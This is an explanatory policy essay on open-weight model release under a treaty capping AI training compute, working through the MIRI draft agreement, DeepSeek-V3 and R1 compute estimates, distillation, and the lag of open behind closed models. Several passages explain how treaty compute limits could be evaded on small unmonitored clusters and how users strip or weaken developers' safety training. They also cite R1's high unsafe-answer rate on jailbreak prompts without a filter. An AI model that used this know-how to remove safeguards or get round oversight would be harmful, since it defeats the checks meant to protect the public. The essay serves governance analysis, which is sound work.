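# Open-weight release rules under a treaty that caps training compute

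## Training caps, open weights and why release matters

A treaty that caps training compute would forbid member states and the companies in them from training AI models with more than a set amount of computation. The aim would be to stop dangerous AI capabilities from appearing or spreading, by controlling the few places where anyone can train a very large model. Open-weight release means publishing a finished model as files that anyone can download and run. Release matters to such a treaty because a cap on training does not govern how models are distributed once they have been made.

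No such treaty is in force. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) provides a full draft text but concedes that the political will for it does not exist. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants governments to halt progress towards AI far beyond human ability. The political will was still missing a year later. President Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, a November 2026 report by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, supports laws that slow the leading developers and coordination with China, but calls a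 stop or pause infeasible and undesirable. The effects of a cap on open models can therefore only be inferred from draft texts and from how published models have behaved so far.

### What publication gives away

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which computers adjust during training until the model predicts its training text well. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, so it can monitor how customers use the model, refuse some requests, and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up all of this control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, describes how anyone can then download, study, modify and share the model and run it on their own machines.

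Open-weight releases provide less than open-source software does. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that most "open" AI releases leave out the training data or the full code, so an outsider can use and alter the model but cannot rebuild it. This hardly matters for a treaty, because someone who has the weights already has the result of the expensive training and does not need to repeat it.

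Researchers can inspect and test an open model in ways they can't with a closed one, and people who could never pay for a large training run can adapt an open model to their own language or trade. Özcan and colleagues cite figures from GitHub, the code-sharing platform, which counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024 and a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America, though they acknowledge that studies of the economic effect of advanced open models are scarce. The same access lets a user remove the safeguards that the developer trained into the model. Ordinary fine-tuning, meaning further training on a small set of new examples, can also weaken those safeguards without the user intending or noticing it.

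A developer that regrets a release can delete its own copy and ask hosting sites to do the same, but it cannot delete or repair the copies that other people hold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI rules through chips, adds that users can strip or forge a model's provenance data, the evidence of who trained it and from what. Licences offer little protection. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its open models, and Özcan and colleagues report allegations that Chinese military users adopted them anyway. Copies are also hard to track, which *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) attributes to the growing number of models in circulation. By mid-2025 the main repository, Hugging Face, hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models.

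### Why the drafts cap compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second, a measure of a machine's speed.) A training cap is the amount of training compute above which a treaty prohibits a training run. Draft treaties usually add a monitored band below the cap, in which a developer may train a model but must declare the run, get approval and admit inspectors.

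Compute attracts treaty drafters because it depends on physical hardware. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips in one or a few data centres that draw a great deal of power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists three further properties: a government can deny chips to a buyer, it can count and measure computing power, and a handful of firms dominate the key steps in making the chips. The paper contrasts chips with data, algorithms and trained models, which are much harder to keep from anyone, and an open-weight release makes a trained model public.

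Training compute is only a proxy for the dangerous capabilities that governments fear. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the resulting system, but nobody can reliably predict these before training. A treaty that relied on test results would allow a dangerous model to be trained before anyone could measure the danger. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide "pause button" for large training runs. They give a second reason for limiting compute, which is that tests cover only dangers somebody has already thought of. They accept that compute is an indirect proxy and that any fixed limit will become outdated as training methods improve.

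OpenAI now argues for a different standard. In November 2026, its *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety thresholds based on capability, with perplexity as the main measure alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues for it as a metric that rival developers could compare.

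That dispute is unresolved for training caps but looks easier to settle for release rules. Drafters lean towards compute for training caps because they can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. By the time a developer considers publishing the weights, the model exists and an outside authority can test it. A release threshold, the line above which a developer may not publish weights or must get approval first, could therefore use tested capability even in a treaty whose training cap is measured in FLOP. The tests would have to be severe, since users of open weights can change the model after testing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists as a priority testing before release for worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining for harm.

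### How to count the compute in a model

A simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or piece of a word. The factor of six is roughly the number of operations that training requires per active parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, go into making the model's prediction, and about four more go into calculating how to adjust the parameter.

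DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, makes a good worked example because its developer published the inputs. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Scher and colleagues use the same figure, rounded to 3 × 10²⁴. The formula counts only active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which splits its parameters into groups and uses only some of the groups for any one token. Using the total would give about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, eighteen times too much, and a treaty that defined "active" vaguely would leave room for dispute over which count to use.

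Chip records provide a check on the figure of 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours for the main training stage, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. That works out to about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, roughly a third of the H100's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic. This is a plausible rate, but the comparison is rough because DeepSeek did much of the work in a faster 8-bit format. An inspector who knew how many chips a site had, and for how many days they ran, could calculate an upper limit on the computation used in any run there without examining the code.

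The formula also omits post-training, which is the further training of an existing model, and the experiments that come before the final run. DeepSeek's post-training took only 5,000 chip-hours, under 0.2 per cent of the main stage. But part of what it taught the model was reasoning from another DeepSeek model, of the R1 series, and the compute behind that model is not counted.

### Why a cap alone stops working

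The case for putting a release rule into a compute treaty runs as follows.

1. Some capability takes a training run larger than the cap.
2. The cap, together with inspection of chips, prevents a state from carrying out that run.
3. As long as training is the only way to get the capability, an inspector who confirms that the state stayed under the cap has also confirmed that the state lacks it.
4. Someone publishes a model that has the capability. The state downloads it, trains nothing and breaks no rule.
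5. The inspector's finding is still correct, but it no longer says anything about what the state can do.

Step 4 is more troubling because running a large model takes far less hardware than training one. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3's weights occupy about 671 gigabytes. The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow clusters of up to sixteen H100 chips outside monitored facilities, and by their count sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. So a model that took 2,048 chips nearly two months to train fits on a cluster that inspectors would never visit. One such cluster might be enough for a small team with one harmful project, but it would serve few users at a time, and a state that wanted to run the model for millions of people would still need large data centres.

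Publishing a model's weights also makes it impractical to fall back on supervising its use, which governments might try if a dangerous model is created. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that such supervision requires monitoring every running copy, and suggests keeping the weights at a few heavily secured sites to limit the number of copies. Once the weights are public, they can't be confined to those sites because anyone can download them.

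How much open-weight release matters depends on the treaty's purpose. The MIRI draft aims to prevent superintelligence by setting the cap low enough that no permitted run would produce a catastrophic model. Under such a treaty, a published model is a concern mainly because others could use it to build a stronger one. Each release would do much more damage to a treaty that also aimed to keep cyberattack or bioweapon capabilities from particular states, because the published model would itself give those states the capabilities. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controls on training would not be enough once a system exists that could cause catastrophe merely by running, and that the additional controls on its use would be more invasive.

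*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) raises a serious objection to release rules themselves. It argues that weights resemble encryption software more than centrifuges, because they are files that travel instantly, and that closing access by itself pushes the security problem into places that governments see less well. It proposes moving control to hardware. This argument seems right about what happens after publication. It is weaker about the period before, when one developer holds the weights of a very large model and a government can identify that developer and find its data centres. The paper still includes norms for model release and safety evaluations before release among the layers of protection it recommends, so the disagreement is over how much a release rule can achieve without chip controls.

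### Four classes of model

A treaty would need separate release rules for legacy models above the cap, models trained legally below it, models above it with an authorised exception, and models from states outside the treaty.

Legacy models are those that developers trained before the treaty entered into force. As of mid-2025, Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap in their draft treaty. One of them is DeepSeek-V3, whose weights are public. A release rule comes too late for published legacy models, so a treaty can only try to limit what people build on them.

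The cap is meant to mark the point where models become dangerous, but developers can build more capable models under the same cap as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that rate held, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 with less than 10²⁴ FLOP a little over a year after its release, and the treaty would allow the developer to publish the model. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty restricts research on training methods to stop this trend. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is another way to get more capability under the cap. The international body that verifies compliance would have approved the training runs in the monitored band and could demand copies of those models, but it would learn of models below the band only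 if someone told it.

The MIRI draft lets its technical body authorise supervised training runs above the cap for purposes such as safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Permission depends on who is training the model and why. If the developer then published the weights, anyone could obtain the model without meeting those conditions. A training permit would therefore need to state separately whether the developer may publish the weights.

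The treaty's rules do not cover models from non-parties, the states that have not joined. The parties can deny those states chips and put pressure on them, and they could forbid their own companies to host or use a non-party's model. But they cannot stop the model files from crossing a border, and a party that wanted to cheat could download them as easily as anyone else. The parties may also not know how large the model is, since the calculation for DeepSeek-V3 works because DeepSeek chose to publish the inputs.

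The remaining legacy models are those whose weights are still closed. Leading closed models have stayed some months ahead of the open ones. On the day a cap took effect, the strongest of them would come from training runs that no party could lawfully repeat, and states without such a model could no longer count on catching up by training their own. Publishing one would be the largest single transfer of capability possible under the treaty, and a treaty that regulated only training would permit it. It is hard to guess whether developers would want to publish. A company that may not build a successor has good reason to guard the model it has, but a government that feared its rivals' closed models might see an advantage in making its own available to everyone.

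## DeepSeek-R1: what a published model gives to other states

In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model built on DeepSeek-V3 that reasons through a problem at length before it answers. Newer open models have since overtaken it, but R1 is still the best case for measuring what other states gain from a published model, because DeepSeek also released six smaller models trained on R1's output and described the work in a detailed paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The paper's figures are evidence of what a state could do with published weights. No compute treaty existed at the time, so the conclusions drawn here about a treaty are inferences.

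DeepSeek began with V3-Base, the version of V3 before any post-training, and trained it with reinforcement learning. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program checked them by comparing a maths result with the known solution or by running code against tests, and training pushed the model towards the answers that scored above the group's average. This raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics contest for American high-school students, from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The resulting model, R1-Zero, mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning and was difficult to read. DeepSeek fixed this with further rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The finished R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the same contest, compared with 79.2 for OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest closed models.

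### What smaller models learned from R1

DeepSeek assembled about 800,000 training samples. Roughly 600,000 were worked solutions to reasoning problems, written by an intermediate version of R1. DeepSeek generated several solutions to each problem and kept those that were correct and readable. The other 200,000 samples covered writing, translation and similar tasks. DeepSeek then fine-tuned six existing open models on the samples, a method called distillation, and used no reinforcement learning on them. Four of the models came from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, and they ranged from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

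Even the smallest model trained on R1's samples scored 28.9 per cent on AIME 2024, against 9.3 per cent for GPT-4o, a much larger closed model from OpenAI that did not reason at length. To test whether the small models needed R1, DeepSeek trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters. It trained one on R1's samples and the other by reinforcement learning alone, as it had trained R1-Zero.

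| Test (per cent solved at first attempt) | 32B model distilled from R1 | 32B model trained by reinforcement learning | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 72.6 | 47.0 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (easier mathematics) | 94.3 | 91.6 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 62.1 | 55.0 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | 57.2 | 40.2 | 65.9 |

The distilled model scored higher on all four tests, by a wide margin on the contest problems and a narrow one on MATH-500, where both models scored near the maximum.

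AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so a single run is a poor guide. When *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) tested a distilled R1 model repeatedly, the model scored anywhere from 60 to 80 per cent. DeepSeek averaged 64 answers to each question, which removes most of that noise. DeepSeek may also have done the reinforcement learning badly. *DAPO* (2025) describes another team's attempt to do better from the same Qwen base model. That team reached 50 per cent on AIME 2024 with half as many training steps, which beats DeepSeek's 47 but is still more than 20 points below the distilled model. Access to R1 therefore improved a model of this size more than either team's best reinforcement learning did.

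All four tests have answers that a program can check, so the experiment is weaker evidence about the abilities treaty members would most want to keep from spreading, such as planning a cyberattack or working through a laboratory procedure.

### The compute that distillation takes

A quick estimate might assume 10,000 tokens in each sample and two passes through the data. By the usual formula, a 32-billion-parameter model would then need:

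6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (800,000 × 10,000 × 2) ≈ 3 × 10²¹ FLOP

The paper's own figures bring this down a little. DeepSeek used 804,745 samples with an average length of 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in all, and made two to three passes:

two passes: 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (8.6 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP

three passes: 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (12.9 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that training the version of R1 that DeepSeek released in May 2025 took 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By that estimate, distilling the 32-billion-parameter model took about 1/2,000 as much compute as training R1.

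The fine-tuning estimate leaves out the compute used to generate the samples, which DeepSeek reports took 5,000 chip-hours. At the speed the chips reached when training V3, that would be about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than the fine-tuning used. The real figure is probably lower, because chips usually do fewer operations per second when they generate text than when they train. Even with the higher figure, generating the samples and fine-tuning would together come to only about 0.2 per cent of R1's compute.

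The larger omission is the pre-training of the student, Qwen2.5-32B, which Alibaba had already done. Pre-training a model of that size on as many tokens as DeepSeek-V3 used would take about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly three times the cap in the MIRI draft. Distillation took little compute because DeepSeek had a strong teacher and a student that Alibaba had published. A state that downloads both models could do the same.

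The fine-tuning could also run on hardware that inspectors would never visit. Sixteen H100 chips, the most that the MIRI draft allows outside monitored facilities, would finish it in about four to five days if they ran as fast as DeepSeek's chips did when training V3. Generating the samples would take another 13 days. A cluster that small would run R1 less efficiently than DeepSeek's did, so a real project would take longer, but probably weeks or months rather than years. A treaty can limit post-training separately, as the MIRI draft does, but counting chips in large data centres would not reveal a breach of this size.

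### What a state gains

The release of R1 gives a state that cannot train at the frontier a finished model to use. Within a week of its release, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model on one ranking from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers. A state could use R1 by paying only for the hardware to run it.

A state that downloaded R1 would get the model without the separate filter that DeepSeek uses on its own service to catch harmful exchanges. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a test with prompts designed to defeat the model's safety training, in which R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9 per cent of the time without the filter and 4.3 per cent with it. People who run R1 on their own machines have to add a filter themselves, and someone with harmful aims would not add one.

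The value of immediate use depends on the model. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody did economically valuable work with R1. By contrast, they think GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do much of the coding work that customers buy from Anthropic. The claim about R1 is sweeping, but it fits DeepSeek's own report that R1 could not use tools such as a search engine and was only modestly better than V3 at software engineering. A state would therefore probably gain more from a leading open model today than it would have gained from R1.

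The state can also improve the model it has downloaded. R1 is the best example, since DeepSeek made it from V3-Base. DeepSeek used 147,000 chip-hours to produce R1-Zero, the fine-tuning samples and R1, which is about 5.5 per cent of the chip-hours it used for V3's main training stage. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, this would cost $294,000. R1 scored about twice as high on AIME 2024 as V3, which scored 39.2 per cent.

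A release threshold based on tested capability can miss what a model could do after further training. DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024, a month before R1. An authority testing V3 would have found middling scores on the mathematics contest, although the underlying base model needed only a small amount of further training to match the best closed models on it. Such an authority would have to leave a wide margin for later gains, or attempt the further training itself before approving a release.

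However, outsiders could not count on repeating DeepSeek's success. The 147,000 hours exclude preparatory experiments on a smaller model and do not account for the skill of the staff. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several attempts to improve the smallest distilled model by reinforcement learning. One group had reported gains of 10 to 15 per cent on mathematics tests, but the retest found no statistically significant improvement. Two other models did somewhat better on AIME 2024, but their gains mostly disappeared on the 2025 contest. Only DeepScaleR improved clearly across the tests. These results show that such training was unreliable for a very small model with the methods of early 2025. A state with better methods might do better now.

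Finally, the state can train other models on the published model's outputs. It could fine-tune a model that already handles the state's language well, or make one small enough to run on modest hardware. At two bytes per parameter, the distilled 32-billion-parameter model occupies 64 gigabytes and fits on one H100. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

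A model can also learn from a closed model's answers. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages used to train V3-Base contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. But the company behind a closed model can cut off customers who collect answers in bulk, which no one can do to a state that runs the teacher model itself. Distillation spread R1's ability to smaller and cheaper models, but, at least in this experiment, all six student models scored below R1 on every test that DeepSeek reported for both.

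### What the weights leave out

A state that downloads R1 still needs chips to run it. R1 uses a great deal of computation for each answer because it writes out its reasoning. On problems from the 2024 mathematics competitions, it averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning, while GPT-4o produced 711 tokens in total. DeepSeek's figures for its training samples allow a rough estimate of a small cluster's output. If 5,000 chip-hours yielded 4.3 billion usable tokens, sixteen chips would yield about 330 million a day, enough for some 38,000 competition problems. That would be ample for a research group but far too little for a national service, so limits on chips would still restrict how widely a state could use a downloaded model.

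The weights also do not contain the training recipe. DeepSeek chose to publish much of it in the R1 paper, including the algorithm, its main settings and the method for scoring answers, but this was not enough for others to reproduce the result straight away. *DAPO* reports that a plain version of DeepSeek's algorithm, run on the same Qwen base model, reached 30 per cent on AIME 2024, against DeepSeek's 47, and that getting to 50 took several further changes. *DAPO* appeared in March 2025, two months after R1, so the missing know-how did not hold others back for long. A rule on publishing weights would not have covered either paper, so a treaty meant to contain training methods would need a separate rule for research.

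A state also cannot turn R1 into the next generation of models without a large training run of its own. The 32-billion-parameter experiments suggest that the base model matters. The same kind of reinforcement learning took V3-Base to 77.9 per cent but the much smaller Qwen model to only 47 per cent. A state that relies on downloaded models can improve them slightly, but it depends on someone else to train and publish a stronger base. A training cap would still keep it from getting one, provided that nobody outside the treaty trained a stronger base and published it.

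### How far open models trail closed ones

Most estimates of how far open models trail closed ones count the months since a closed model first reached the open model's score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) makes this comparison on an index of mostly difficult tests. In June 2026 Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model had reached 60 by June. An open model can therefore be only a few months behind and still be much less capable, if closed models have recently improved sharply.

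Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measures the gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months and 7 points, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap has widened slightly since October 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, used outside data in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* to put the gap for 2025 at four to eight months, and reported that it had narrowed over two years.

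AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, uses AISI's own tests of cyberattack skills and puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier. On a set of 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts per model at each task, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where an attack takes 32 steps and would occupy a human expert for roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI regards this second result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and they contain no active defenders. It had previously measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September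 2025.

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. Epoch AI used its own cyber index, so the difference between its estimate and AISI's does not show that the lag has grown since July.

All these numbers depend heavily on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones that developers cannot train towards, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may exaggerate the gap when testers run open models through outside providers that degrade them. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for cyber work at its release but significantly weaker than the best closed American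 models. The newsletter Interconnects, by contrast, objects that both CAISI and Epoch AI test models in bare, standardised setups, without the coding tools the models were trained to use. AISI also thinks that its setup slightly underestimates open models. Four to seven months is a reasonable summary of the published estimates, but the true lag on unfamiliar work could well be longer.

### Whether a lag of months makes release harmless

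Supporters of open release can argue that a model some months behind the frontier gives nobody a decisive advantage, because by the time it can find a certain kind of software flaw, companies and governments have had a better closed model for months and have had the chance to fix the flaw. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, though it calls the window short and does not conclude that release is safe.

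The argument has a problem even without a treaty, because a dangerous ability does not become harmless when a stronger model exists elsewhere. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. A head start helps only where defenders manage to use it. The lag is also the wrong comparison for a state that cannot train large models. Its gain is the difference between the published model and whatever it could have built alone, which may be years of progress.

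A training cap weakens the argument further. The lag persists today because closed models keep improving while open developers follow them. If a cap stopped the best closed models at their present level, and open developers kept improving at the pace closed ones had set, the lag would disappear after about four months, based on Epoch AI's figure. Defenders would get time to prepare only once, rather than with each new closed model.

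Whether open developers could keep up that pace depends on where the treaty sets the cap. Epoch AI estimates that several leading open models of late 2025 and early 2026 took between 4 and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Its figure for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵. A cap near GPT-5's level would let open developers use more than ten times as much compute as those open models took, and they could catch up lawfully. A cap of 10²⁴, as in the MIRI draft, would stop them from training even another R1. They would have to rely on post-training, distillation from closed models that remained on sale, and more efficient methods.

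Epoch AI's data suggest that progress of this kind is possible. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, took an estimated 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, only 5 per cent more than the May 2025 version of R1, and scored 146.5 on the capabilities index against R1's 142.2. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, so this is weak evidence at best. If the difference is real, DeepSeek's models improved in six months by about half the average gap between open and closed models, with almost no increase in training compute. Under a low cap the lag would probably still close, but more slowly, and even more slowly if the treaty also restricted research on training methods.

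Today's lag is also a poor guide to how long open developers would take to catch up after a freeze. AISI counts Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen, and it does not claim that open models will repeat those jumps on the same schedule. If a freeze came just after such a jump, open developers could stay behind for longer than seven months.

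A frozen frontier would help defenders by stopping the threat from growing. Once open models had caught up, attackers and defenders would have tools of similar strength, and defenders could keep fixing the flaws those tools can find. For software, this might make it tolerable that open models catch up. It would be less reassuring for biological weapons, because vaccines and other defences take far longer to prepare than a software patch. It would not help a treaty meant to keep particular states from gaining a capability.

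## The MIRI draft agreement and its treatment of published models

The MIRI draft of November 2025 sets a training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, low enough to stop an open developer from training another DeepSeek-R1. But it has no general rule on publishing weights. If a company already had a much stronger model when the treaty took effect, none of the fifteen articles would clearly stop it from publishing the weights afterward.

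### The limits on training

The United States and China would govern the treaty through an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, though it could later admit other states. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work of verification, and each Council member could veto its decisions. Apart from authorised exceptions, Scher and colleagues set these limits:

- No one may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
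- Before a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer's government must report the code, the data and the estimated compute. The run can start only when American and Chinese inspectors at the site have approved it in writing, and it may use only training methods on an approved list.
- No one may use more than 10²³ FLOP in a post-training run.

Anyone may carry out a run below 10²² FLOP without telling the technical body.

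The draft defines post-training more broadly than AI developers do. Besides fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, it includes any training of a model that existed before the treaty. Without this addition, a developer could download an old model, resume its pre-training and claim the full allowance of 10²⁴ FLOP. Post-training between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP needs approval like any other run of that size. Low-precision operations count in full, so DeepSeek's use of 8-bit arithmetic would not reduce its total.

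### Models that already exist

The cap is lower than the training compute of the 50 to 100 legacy models that Scher and colleagues counted in mid-2025. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the draft estimates that about 30 models had passed even 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the START treaty of 1991 as precedents for a limit below what states already have. The naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships under the first, and the second required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than 4,000 warheads each. The comparison fails for open models because inspectors can watch a battleship being scrapped but cannot find every copy of a published file.

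According to the draft's commentary, the weights of many legacy models will probably be public, and it is infeasible to stop people from using these models but feasible to stop large modifications. The draft therefore sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training.

Leaving old models in use is reasonable if they are safe. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by being run. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the longer negotiations take, the more dangerous the legacy models exempt from the cap will be.

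The commentary discusses legacy models whose weights are public, but the same limit applies to closed ones. Their owners could not train them much further, but could still run them, publish them or sell access to them.

### Whether a limit of 10²³ FLOP is enough

DeepSeek's figures for R1 make it possible to test the post-training limit. The estimates below use the usual formula for fine-tuning. For work that DeepSeek reported in chip-hours, they assume its chips ran at the same speed as when training V3.

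| Further training of an existing model | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on R1's samples | 1.7 to 2.5 × 10²¹ | No report needed |
| The same, plus generating the samples | Up to 8.5 × 10²¹ | No report needed |
| Fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 on the same samples, three passes | 2.9 × 10²¹ | No report needed |
| All the work of turning V3-Base into R1 | About 1.8 × 10²³ | Banned as a single run |

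Distillation on this scale takes a fortieth to a sixtieth of the permitted compute. It also falls below 10²² FLOP, the level at which the technical body would learn of it. A developer could train the 32-billion-parameter model on about 52 billion tokens, twelve times the length of DeepSeek's sample set, before reaching that level. The list of approved methods would not restrict this training either, because it applies only to runs above 10²² FLOP.

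Turning V3-Base into R1 probably took less than 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, since reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text, which uses chips less fully than training does. DeepSeek also did the work in several runs. The draft applies its limit to each post-training run and has no rule for adding up successive runs on one model. When weights are published, different groups can do those runs, with one releasing an improved model and another training it further. A cumulative limit would close this gap, but to enforce it an inspector would need a reliable record of how every copy had been trained.

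The post-training limit is difficult to enforce even for a single large run, because a group could exceed it on hardware that the treaty lets it keep unsupervised. The draft allows up to sixteen H100s outside monitored sites. By Scher and colleagues' optimistic estimate, these would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. At that rate they would reach the limit of 10²³ in 73 days, or in about seven months at the speed of DeepSeek's chips.

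A group that hid a larger cluster would finish sooner and might well escape notice. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that sites of roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents or more are mostly detectable if nobody tries to conceal them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. A hundred such chips fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside, and could perform 10²³ FLOP in twelve days at the optimistic rate.

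Whether this makes the limit a failure depends on the treaty's purpose. Distillation mostly spreads an ability that some model already has, while reinforcement learning can make a model more capable than the models it learned from, so it is the greater concern for a treaty against superintelligence. For reinforcement learning, the limit seems sensible given the methods of early 2025, since it falls below the estimate for R1, but only by a little. If post-training became more efficient at the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues cite for training in general, the R1 work would fit under 10²³ FLOP in a little over six months. They warn that an innovation making much better use of fine-tuning could endanger the agreement with little notice, which is one reason they also restrict research.

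The limit is too high for a treaty that tries to keep a capability from particular states. Lowering it would not help much, because to catch the distillation of R1, the technical body would have to police runs that sixteen H100s can finish in a few days. It would be far easier to stop the developer from publishing the teacher model.

### What the articles and the staged plan say about publication

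Article VIII contains the only explicit ban on publishing. It bars members from funding, hosting, teaching or publishing prohibited research. The technical body could prohibit several kinds of research, including work on better methods for training general-purpose models, more efficient AI chips and decentralised training. DeepSeek's paper on R1 might well qualify, because it explains how to make an existing base model much more capable. R1's weights fit the category less easily, since they do not contain the training method.

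The technical body could try to apply the article on restricted research to model releases. One of its divisions interprets the boundaries of restricted research, and its Director-General may change them immediately, for thirty days, if delay would pose a security risk. This might hold up a single alarming release. It would be a poor permanent rule, since either country could veto it and the developer could reasonably object that a finished model is not research. Article I also forbids members to permit activities that "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence). But it refers to such activities "as described in this Agreement", and the later articles do not list publication among them.

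Article XIII comes closest to a pre-release review. The technical body may test any model that results from a declared training run, and it uses the results to decide whether the treaty's thresholds need to change. It cannot use them to block a release. It can pause a run if the model shows worrying capabilities, but developers normally publish after the run has finished. Under the same article, a member state gets access to a model it did not train only if the owner agrees. This protects companies from having inspectors pass their models to rival governments, but it also leaves the owner free to give everyone access by publishing the weights.

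The enforcement articles concern chips, training and research. Article IX requires national agencies to enforce the research ban and provides for interviews with researchers. Article X protects whistleblowers and gives inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's approval. Under Article XI, if the Council finds a violation, it can make a state give up hardware or call for sanctions. Article XII permits sabotage or military strikes as a last resort against attempts to build superintelligence. These powers would do little against a published model, because the release breaks no rule and destroying the developer's data centre would leave every downloaded copy intact.

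The parties could add a release rule under Article XIV, which lets the Executive Council amend the treaty by consensus and provides for a review conference every three years. China and the United States would both have to agree. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same three compute limits, but its council has 15 members and settles most matters by majority, so neither country alone could block a change to the training limits. China and the United States are probably more likely to accept the MIRI version, but it would let either of them keep open release unregulated.

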